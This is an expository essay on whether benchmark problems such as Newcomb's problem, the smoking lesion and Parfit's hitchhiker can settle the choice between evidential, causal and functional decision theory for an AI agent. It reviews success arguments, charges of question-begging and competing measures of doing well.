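# Can the choice of test problems decide which decision theory an AI should use?

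## Three decision theories and the problems that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Most theories share the same basic method. They assign each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. For each act, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent should choose the act with the highest one. The theories differ in which probabilities they use to calculate it.

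A natural way to choose one of these theories for an agent is to try each on a set of problems and keep the one whose followers end up best off. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes the decision theorist's job in much this way, likening the theorist to both an engineer who invents theories and a scientist who tests them. The tests are thought experiments, and their results follow from the description of the problem. The method is hard to use because the main theories pick the same act in ordinary problems and differ only in unusual ones, so somebody has to decide which unusual problems to include in the test.

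### The three rules

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. Her mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying makes a pass more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to the case. The student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she studies, a pass is worth 1 to her and a fail −8; if she doesn't, a pass is worth 5 and a fail −2. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and going out has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

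That calculation is an instance of evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent following EDT chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world and u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. P(s | a) is the conditional probability of *s* given *a*: the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of *a*. In plain words, the agent asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had done *a*.

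Critics of EDT object that good news and good effects are different things. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore counts only what the act can bring about. An agent following CDT maximises

U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s),

and the states must be ones that the act cannot cause or prevent. "She passes" is no longer a proper state for the student, because studying affects it. She has to use states such as "she would pass either way" (20%), "she would pass only if she studied" (70%) and "she would fail either way" (10%). The sums come out at 0.1 and −0.6 again. The philosopher David Lewis called states of this kind dependency hypotheses. CDT has several other formulations, which agree on cases like Newcomb's problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's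 *Causal Decision Theory*.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the contrast between EDT and CDT in statistical terms, using two averages over a population of agents. EDT corresponds to the average utility of the agents who in fact do *a*, and CDT to the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made every agent do *a*. The two averages can differ whenever a third factor influences both the act and the outcome, which is known in medical research as confounding.

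Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the idea that an agent's choice is the output of a procedure, and that the same procedure may be running elsewhere, or somebody there may be modelling it. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one of them working properly and showing 3159 while the other shows 7336. An FDT agent likewise asks what would follow if the procedure it is running gave a certain output, and it lets everything that depends on that output change as well.

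In symbols, CDT and FDT can share a piece of machinery from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *do* operation sets one variable in a diagram of causes by hand and then recomputes only what lies downstream of it. Leaving aside anything the agent observes first, the two rules are:

- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[u | do(act = a)]
- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[u | do(output of the decision function = a)]

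The CDT agent changes a physical event in its picture of the world, while the FDT agent changes a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this creates difficulties. The output of a function on a given input could not have been different, so the FDT agent must reason about something logically impossible. It also needs a diagram of what depends on what, including non-causal dependence, and nobody has a general method for working out such a diagram from observation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

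When an act correlates only with things it causes, all three formulas give the same number. This is true of the student's exam and of most choices about umbrellas and insurance. To tell the theories apart, a tester needs a Newcomb-like problem, in which an act correlates with something valuable it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

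Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out conditions that most tellings leave unsaid. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and nobody can alter the contents after that. The agent knows the whole set-up. It cares only about the money from this one occasion, so it has no reputation to protect for the next round. The payoffs are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
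|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. Treating dollars as utility, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the evidential agent's one-boxing figure. This is a slip, and they give the correct $990,000 when they do the same sum for the functional agent.)

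A CDT agent starts from the fact that its choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box. Let *p* be the probability that this box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. The agent therefore takes both boxes, even though it can work out that the predictor has very probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the reasoning with a friend who has seen inside the boxes and wants the agent to have as much money as possible. Whatever the friend saw, she would signal "take both", so the agent can follow her advice without seeing the signal or even having such a friend.

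An FDT agent also takes one box. It calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but for a different reason. A good predictor must have some working model of the agent's decision procedure, so when the agent imagines the procedure giving another answer, it imagines the prediction changing too. The agent doesn't have to believe that anything travels backwards in time.

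The problem doesn't require a predictor that is 99% accurate. Lewis shows in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the evidential agent takes one box whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Neal uses this to argue that a Newcomb problem could be staged today with ordinary statistics about people and no mind-reading, although he thinks the right choice in such a case is to take both boxes. The puzzle can also arise without a predictor. Two prisoners who reason exactly alike, and who each choose in a separate room whether to betray the other, are in the same position, because each one's loyalty is a sign of the other's but doesn't cause it.

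Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate over the problem without a consensus.

### The smoking lesion

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, EDT and FDT would tie. The usual case against EDT uses the smoking lesion problem, in which a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s is true. Smoking does not cause cancer, and an inherited condition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the problem, this condition is a lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to it, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

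If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem. The EDT agent calculates an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so it refrains. The CDT agent smokes because smoking adds $1,000 and does not change the risk of cancer. The FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning and the cancer does not depend on what its decision procedure outputs.

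Yudkowsky and Soares support this different treatment of lesions and predictors by considering commitments. A CDT agent would accept a chance to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. But it would refuse to bind itself never to smoke, because that wouldn't protect it from cancer. The two problems therefore differ somewhat even by causal standards.

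EDT's apparent failure here is open to doubt. Its defenders reply that such a lesion would have to work through a desire, and that an agent can notice its own desires. Once the agent knows whether it has the craving, it learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT permits smoking. This argument is called the tickle defence. A drawback, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a version of EDT built on it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also object that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so there would be no correlation to fear, and the agent in the problem in effect has a false belief. They conclude that the smoking lesion is "badly confused" and that philosophers should drop it. Sjölander, by contrast, uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial. Yudkowsky and Soares's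 objection seems right in that the verdict against EDT holds only for an agent that cannot detect its own cravings and whose evidence comes from people who decide differently from it.

### Transparent boxes and the desert

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Greene traces the idea to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their version, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 too.

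Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. An EDT agent's choice gives it no further evidence about their contents, so it compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only the second, and takes both. A CDT agent does the same. But the predictor can foresee this, so such agents almost always find the second box empty and get $1,000.

The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 where it is. It uses the sight of a full box only to identify the question its procedure is answering, which is what to do on seeing a full box. It then works out how the whole episode would tend to go under each answer, instead of taking the full box as given. If the answer is "take one", the box is full 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% the agent can still take the $1,000, for an expected total of $990,010. If the answer is "take both", the expected total is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.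 Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative, leads to the same choice. It selects a plan for all possible observations using the probabilities held before any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people find it strange to walk away from $1,000 in plain view when the million is already certain.

They answer that the same people often feel otherwise about a stranded traveller. In Parfit's story from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises the only passing driver a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home he will have nothing to gain by paying. The driver can see this in his face, and he spends the night in the desert. Parfit says the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise,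 because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Decision theorists use a harsher version called Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveller will die if left behind, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. The ride costs $1,000, payable in the city, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. EDT and CDT agents would keep their money once they reached the city, for the same reason that they take both transparent boxes, so the driver usually leaves them behind. The FDT agent pays. If the driver is equally accurate with honest passengers, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $990,000 for an agent that would not.

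### The verdicts side by side

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT | Who ends up better off, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | EDT and FDT agents, about $990,000 to $11,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain (smoke, with the tickle defence) | Smoke | Smoke | CDT and FDT agents, by $1,000 at equal risk of the lesion |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | FDT agents, about $990,000 to $11,000 |
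| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | FDT agents, who usually get the ride |

FDT is never behind on these problems if we score agents by their average utility over many repetitions, the measure Yudkowsky and Soares favour. A causal decision theorist can instead compare what the agent got with what it would have got by choosing otherwise in front of the same boxes. On that measure, two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead in both versions of Newcomb's problem, and so does the traveller who keeps his money. An evidential decision theorist can point out that people who refrain from smoking in the lesion world die of cancer far less often than people who smoke. No theory leads on every problem if its rivals choose the measure. Sjölander complains that authors frequently declare one decision theory better than another without defining good performance.

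## The argument from success and the charge that it is circular

Many evidential decision theorists think that Newcomb's problem settles the dispute between their theory and CDT, because one-boxers end up so much richer than two-boxers. By the late 1970s one-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in a talk in November 1978 and published the reply in 1981. Philosophers still call the one-boxers' reasoning the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. It is the best-known success argument, that is, an argument that a theory's advice is rational because its followers end up better off.

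### From average wealth to rational choice

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, defend the argument, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces their version in numbered steps. In outline:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

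Ahmed and Price conclude that if everybody knows the strategy CDT rejects will do better on average, it is rational to play that strategy.

The first step needs no experiment because it follows from the description of the problem, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

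The second step excludes luck. A lottery winner ends up richer than someone who didn't buy a ticket, but nobody could have foreseen that. *Riches and Rationality*, by Gallow, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe protests that she was unlucky and could have won $1,001,000. Erica answers that they should imagine playing over and over. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that a player's average winnings are close to the expected figure approaches 100%, so Chloe could have predicted that she would end up poorer than Erica. Wells stipulates that the players believe each round is the only one and forget it afterwards, so that reputation plays no role.

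Causal decision theorists accept the first two steps. They deny that anything follows about what it is rational to do, and Wells considers two ways of filling the gap. One uses a general principle about expected return:

- In Newcomb's problem, only one-boxing maximises expected return.
- A choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
- So one-boxing is the only rational choice.

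The neutral-sounding "expected return" of $900,000 comes from weighting each outcome by its probability *given the act*, which is the evidential formula V(a). The second premise therefore amounts to EDT itself, which causalists deny. The argument begs the question because it rests on a premise that nobody who rejects the conclusion has reason to accept.

Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT, and this needs explaining. An evidentialist may say the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not. This version needs no formula for expected return and starts from a fact that both sides accept. The inference is the same kind people make when they credit a good harvest to good farming.

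### Bluecomb

Wells tests this inference on a game he calls Bluecomb. There are again two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. A day earlier, an observer looked at the agent's eyes, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they seemed blue, and left it empty if not. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays once a month and always takes only the opaque box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Almost every month, Blue makes $1,000,000 and Green makes $1,000.

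Nobody thinks that Blue is playing well. He leaves $1,000 on the table each month for no reason, and Green could not have done any better than he did. Suppose the observer judges eye colour correctly 90% of the time. The average winnings are then:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue eyes | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Other eyes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

If blue-eyed agents all take one box and the others all take both, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. These are the same averages as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, so a person who saw only the winnings could not tell which game the agents had played.

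Wells now imagines an "insane" theory that advises one-boxing in Bluecomb and a "sane" theory that advises two-boxing. Followers of the insane theory tend to have blue eyes, so they are richer on average. It would be absurd to infer that their theory gives better advice, since the observer's fondness for blue eyes explains the whole gap. (The insane theory is not EDT. The agent knows its own eye colour, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the matter, and an EDT agent takes both boxes.)

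Wells then changes how the predictor works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it scans the agent's brain for some neural property E and expects one-boxing if and only if it finds E. It predicts well because one-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. On Wells's account, E now has the same role as blue eyes, and one-boxers are rich because they tend to have a property that the predictor rewards, not because of the quality of their decisions.

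Bluecomb refutes the general principle that the agents who foreseeably end up richer must be the ones choosing well. It refutes the success argument in Newcomb's problem only if E is like eye colour, and an evidentialist has a reason to say it isn't.

### Riches for the irrational

Wells develops a reply that goes back to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, which concluded that if a skilled predictor pays people well for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed, but he wrote that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", because "rewarded" suggests that the irrational choice brings the money about. He said two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", since there was no million in the box by the time they chose.

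A causalist may be willing to commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but this doesn't weaken the reply. According to a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, causalists generally grant this and still maintain that one-boxing itself is irrational.

Lewis went on to ask whether his opponents had to accept the moral too. He hoped that everyone could agree, whatever rationality turned out to be, that a good enough predictor could arrange for the irrational to get rich. To find out, he imagined that the predictor changes sides. It now announces that it will leave the million only for agents whom it expects to make the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. Let p₁ be the agent's probability that the million is there given that it takes one box, and p₂ the same probability given that it takes both. An EDT agent prefers one box when p₁ is greater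 than p₂ + 0.001. There are three cases:

- If p₁ is less than p₂ + 0.001, one-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor leaves the million for expected one-boxers. But then p₁ is close to 1 and p₂ close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice and the million goes to expected two-boxers. Then p₁ is close to 0 and p₂ close to 1, another contradiction.
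- If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Then p₁ and p₂ are both about 0, so p₁ cannot exceed p₂ by the required 0.001.

The new game is therefore impossible. Once an EDT agent learns that a predictor will pay a large sum for a certain choice, that choice becomes rational by EDT's standard. Some of Lewis's colleagues suggested that this conclusion could be avoided because the agent might already be certain that it will do the rational thing and take both boxes, which would leave p₁ undefined. Lewis answered that an agent who is certain of what it will do has stopped deliberating.

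The proof kept Lewis from drawing the conclusion he wanted. Unlike a causalist, an evidentialist can never know, while choosing, that the option they consider irrational is the one that comes with riches. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that predictors can make irrational choosers rich in this way, except by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff.

### Which agents face the same choice?

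Arif Ahmed, the most prominent defender of EDT in this debate, endorses the success argument in the seventh chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He accepts that two-boxing is best whatever the opaque box contains, but this "looks beside the point" to him. He thinks causalists have only an intuition that it matters what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. He counters that in imagined repetitions of the problem, people who care about this keep doing worse than people who ignore it.

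Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post on the chapter, makes the same complaint about evidentialists, who he says merely have an intuition that such things don't matter and give up a guaranteed $1,000 for it. He describes the choices in Newcomb's problem differently from Ahmed. A one-boxer who won $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, so leaving with the smaller sum is no great achievement, while a two-boxer who won $1,000 would otherwise have had nothing. Schwarz compares the success argument to an advertisement that urges readers to buy a first-class ticket because everyone in first class is rich. He also imagines a host who offers a five-star menu to guests with a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The guests who endorsed CDT eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

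Evidentialists can agree about the dinner and about Bluecomb without giving up the argument. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica holds that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, a view Gallow traces to Ahmed's book. By that standard, Blue and Green face different choices, because Blue knows that his eyes are blue and Green knows that his are not. Erica and Chloe had the same information and differed only in how they acted on it.

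An evidentialist can also point to how the money is distributed. Blue's eyes stay blue whether he takes one box or two, and among agents who know that their eyes are blue, the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is correlated with the choice. Among agents who know only what a Newcomb agent knows, the one-boxers are $799,000 ahead, and no information available to them beforehand would divide them into favoured and unfavoured groups. The two games do differ here, because although an agent can change neither E nor its eye colour by choosing, it can learn about E only through its choice.

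Gallow gives Chloe a rejoinder that Gibbard and Harper had already made. She reminds Erica of an earlier game with two transparent boxes, in which both women saw that the million was missing. A third player, Fred, saw the million and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, yet he went home richer than she did. Chloe asks why his riches aren't evidence of his rationality if Erica's are evidence of hers. Erica replies that Fred had different evidence, so he faced a different choice.

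According to Schwarz, Ahmed gives a similar answer. Ahmed says that an outcome is foreseeable only relative to what the agent knows, and that an agent who can see an empty box cannot foresee getting a million. Schwarz accepts this as a definition but asks why anyone should judge a decision rule by it. To work out what is "foreseeable" in Ahmed's sense, one uses conditional probabilities to calculate the expected payoff from the agent's information at the time of decision. An EDT agent decides in the same way, so using "foreseeably" in step 3 reintroduces the premise that spoiled Wells's first reconstruction.

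The appeal to shared evidence faces another problem if we change Bluecomb so that the agents have never learned their own eye colour. One-boxers still tend to have blue eyes, so taking one box is now good news about the agent's eyes. If the correlation is strong enough, an EDT agent takes one box. An FDT agent takes both, for the same reason that it smokes in the lesion problem, because its eye colour does not depend on its decision procedure. A committed evidentialist can accept this result. To a causalist, the EDT agent seems to be paying $1,000 for evidence that its eyes are blue, when the only change from the original Bluecomb is that it does not know their colour.

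### What the two-boxer could have had

The causalist reply also relies on a disputed notion. Wells says that welfare reflects rationality only when circumstances outside the agents' control gave them an equal opportunity to succeed. By circumstances he means Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which are causal by definition. The contents of the opaque box therefore count as part of an agent's circumstances, so two-boxers faced worse circumstances than one-boxers. Someone who doubts that causal dependence is what matters in a decision has no reason to divide up the agents' situations this way, so an evidentialist can deny a premise Wells needs to call the success argument unsound.

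Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the notion of opportunity more directly. He takes a thought experiment of Harry Frankfurt's from the debate on free will and alters it in stages. Jones is about to vote by pressing button M for McCain or button O for Obama. A neurosurgeon, Black, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that can detect a pattern that must occur before Jones decides to press M. If the pattern occurs, Black will make Jones choose Obama. It never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers would say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never intervened.

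In a later version, Black can control only the voting machine. If the chip detects the pattern, he resets the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. This time Jones can press M, but Ahmed argues that Jones still has no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black has made sure that the conditions for doing so will never occur together.

Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black resets the machine to pay an extra million dollars whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern never occurs, and he presses O and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box, and Black's decision comes about seven seconds before Jones's. If Jones could not vote for McCain in the version with the voting machine, then by the same reasoning he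 cannot press M here without getting a million. But he can press M, so he can get a million and has no grounds to complain that he never had the chance.

Ahmed presents this as a conditional conclusion, and it applies only to people who agree that Black takes away Jones's opportunities. A causalist can deny that he does, because the pattern had not occurred and the machine was still set to pay nothing for M. If Jones had pressed M, he would have got nothing, which is the outcome Ahmed says was not open to him. The example has some value because it makes a causalist choose between two attractive ideas about opportunity, but it doesn't supply a notion of opportunity that both sides already accept.

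Schwarz thinks the relevant comparison holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, and two-boxers do better on that comparison. Ahmed objects in a footnote that every reason for using it begs the question. Schwarz agrees, but adds that the same is true of Ahmed's reasons for comparing agents by their information, and of FDT defenders' reasons for treating an agent who sees a full box and an agent who sees an empty box as being in the same situation. He concludes that arguments of this type always beg the question when used to decide between decision rules.

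The circularity doesn't damage the two sides equally, though. One-boxers use the success argument to change a causalist's mind, so it fails if a causalist has no reason to accept one of its premises. The causalist's reply only has to show that causalists can explain the wealth of one-boxers without giving up any of their views, so it can rely on causalist premises. Those premises would beg the question if someone used the reply to prove that two-boxing is rational. So the argument neither refutes CDT nor gives anyone a reason to adopt it, which leaves the two sides in deadlock, as Lewis thought.

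Intuition doesn't obviously settle the dispute. Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) gives each theory a professor who follows it to embarrassing results. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into special wall outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet scans whoever approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them whether or not they touch it, and the shock from a distance is slightly worse. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a pleasant melody for anyone who touches it. Causey touches the outlet because he is better off doing so whichever prediction it made, while the children and first-year students who walk past are unharmed.

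His colleague Professor Evidentia wants to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. A week earlier, a device predicted whether she would fire, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted she would not. Firing now would be strong evidence that the twenty shocks never happened. The visitor remembers whether they happened and begs her not to fire.

Most readers will feel that both professors are crazy. But Elga thinks the two situations differ only in inessential details, so anyone who condemns Causey should side with Evidentia. He suspects that these details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the cases, and thinks defenders of either theory should explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting. The taunt about riches relies on the same intuitions as the story of Causey and his outlets, and the fact that it concerns money doesn't make them more reliable.

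### A test for question-begging

Every success argument needs a premise that links scores to rationality. The premise may concern which problems count, which agents it is fair to compare, or what to measure, which the theories themselves disagree about. Once the premise is stated in full, we can ask whether someone who follows the losing theory has a reason to accept it that does not depend on already accepting the winning theory. If not, the argument begs the question. Disliking the conclusion is not enough to show that the argument is circular, since any good argument against a theory will be unwelcome to its followers.

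The principle that rational choices maximise expected return fails the test, because a causalist would have no reason to accept it in the evidential sense unless they had already converted to EDT. The use of Bluecomb against the insane theory passes, because EDT, CDT and FDT agents who know their own eye colour all take both boxes there. They can therefore all see that Blue's wealth is not due to good decisions, without favouring one theory over another.

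An argument from success can pass the test and still establish little. Weatherson maintains that for almost any pair of theories, there is some problem in which the first does better on average and another in which the second does. He argues that a win in one problem therefore means little unless the losing theory never wins elsewhere. Wells believes he has a problem that passes the test and counts against EDT. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines what is in the box for every agent, and the evidential agents end up poorer.

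## What it means for a decision theory to do well

Wells finds that evidential agents end up poorer in his coin toss, but he had to choose which two amounts of money to compare. In Newcomb's problem, this choice affects which theory wins more than any detail of the boxes does. Writers on the subject use at least four measures of success, often without saying which one they mean. Someone who has chosen a measure can sometimes tell which theory will win before looking at any problem.

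### Newcomb's problem scored four ways

The simplest measure is the average wealth of the people who act in a certain way. In the version of Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, this is $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. EDT agents maximise the same quantity, so no theory can beat EDT on this problem or any other if a tester grades each act by the average wealth of the people who chose it on the same information.

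Causal decision theorists usually look at the gain over the alternative, which is how much more an agent got than it would have got by acting otherwise. In Newcomb's problem, this gain is $1,000 for a two-boxer and −$1,000 for a one-boxer, regardless of the predictor's accuracy or the size of the prize.

A tester can also ask what would happen if a whole population adopted a theory imposed on it. The answer depends on how the predictor works, which most descriptions of the problem leave out. If the predictor examines people closely enough to stay 99% accurate after the change, a population of EDT agents would average $990,000 and a population of CDT agents $11,000. If it instead relies on age and education, and fills half the boxes on that basis, imposing either theory would leave half the boxes full. CDT agents would then average $501,000 and EDT agents $500,000.

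The last measure is a policy's expected utility calculated from the prior, the probabilities the agent holds before seeing any evidence. Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, proposed it in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so the only policies to compare are taking one box and taking both. Taking one box scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000, provided that the prediction depends on the policy under the prior.

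MacAskill objected that, under this measure, someone whose prior favours avocado sandwiches would have to order avocado even after tasting both kinds and finding that they prefer hummus. Demski replied that the measure applies to policies. By the prior, "order whichever kind I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado whatever happens", so the person orders hummus. The measure is harder to accept when an agent can already see that following the best policy will ruin it, as in MacAskill's Bomb problem.

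Choosing the prior doesn't remove the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning either. Greene considers Christopher Meacham's theory, which tells agents to follow the plan they would have chosen using their initial probabilities. On a causal reading, a plan can influence only predictions that haven't been made yet, so its value depends on the probability the agent initially gave to living before the prediction. If that probability is below about 0.1%, the theory recommends two-boxing, even with a nearly perfect predictor.

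| Measure | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth of those who act this way | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Gain over the alternative | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Average if everyone had to follow a theory that advises it, and the predictor stayed 99% accurate | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The same, if half the boxes were full regardless | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Expected utility by the prior, if the prediction depends on the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |

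Greene explains most of these differences by asking what an experimenter would vary. He borrows a version of the problem in which a rich psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, she put a million dollars in your bank account if she expected you to refuse. An experimenter who varies only the act, and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, will find that people who accept the bill are $1,000 better off than they would have been. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory, and lets the psychologist examine each kind of agent, the theories that recommend refusing do much better. An experimenter who controls nothing correlated with the act, and just records the averages, gets the evidentialist's result. Greene concludes that, for anyone who thinks in causal terms, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, not how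 to define expected utility.

He prefers to vary the theory. He argues that once we have removed all differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd if being rational were a further handicap. The argument is appealing, but a causalist will say that differences in luck remain, because some agents found a million dollars in their account and others didn't.

### Acts, agents and decision procedures

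MacAskill approaches the same difficulty through distinctions from moral philosophy. We can evaluate acts, characters, motives, rules and ways of deciding. A standard for judging something can differ from a good method of meeting that standard. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates the opponent's king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of bishops. Likewise, a utilitarian can hold that right acts are those that maximise total wellbeing and still advise people not to calculate it before every act.

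CDT and EDT, on his account, are standards for judging acts. He could not tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper what FDT is meant to judge, because the paper supports its claim that FDT does best with several different measures. He finds passages about:

- how much utility agents who follow FDT get
- how much an agent would get on average if it faced the same dilemma repeatedly
- how much agents get "in expectation", with no indication of when the expectation is taken or by which formula
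- how much utility theories "tend to achieve in practice"
- how well a theory does on "fair" problems
- how well an agent does in possible worlds other than the one it is in

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much an agent can lose in its actual situation by following the policy that does better on average. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. She sends the demand only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts this of someone who would refuse. A victim who would pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand. This policy leaves it $100 better off on average over all the ways things could have gone, but once the demand has arrived, refusing costs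 it $999,000 more than paying.

The charge of vagueness is a little harsh, since Yudkowsky and Soares do at one point define "utility achieved" as the average an agent could expect from facing a dilemma repeatedly. But the definition leaves open whether to compare the agents who happen to follow each theory or to ask what would happen if one agent switched theories. They also concede in their conclusion that they don't know, on a formal level, "what optimality consists in".

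MacAskill thinks that when FDT's proponents ask which theory does best, they most often mean the one that would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime. If so, they are looking for the best decision procedure, and FDT is not a direct rival of CDT and EDT. A supporter of CDT can say that betraying the other prisoner is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that it is still better to be a cooperative person, since others can often tell what sort of person someone is. MacAskill calls this view global CDT, because it applies the causal standard to acts, characters and everything else. He finds it more plausible than FDT.

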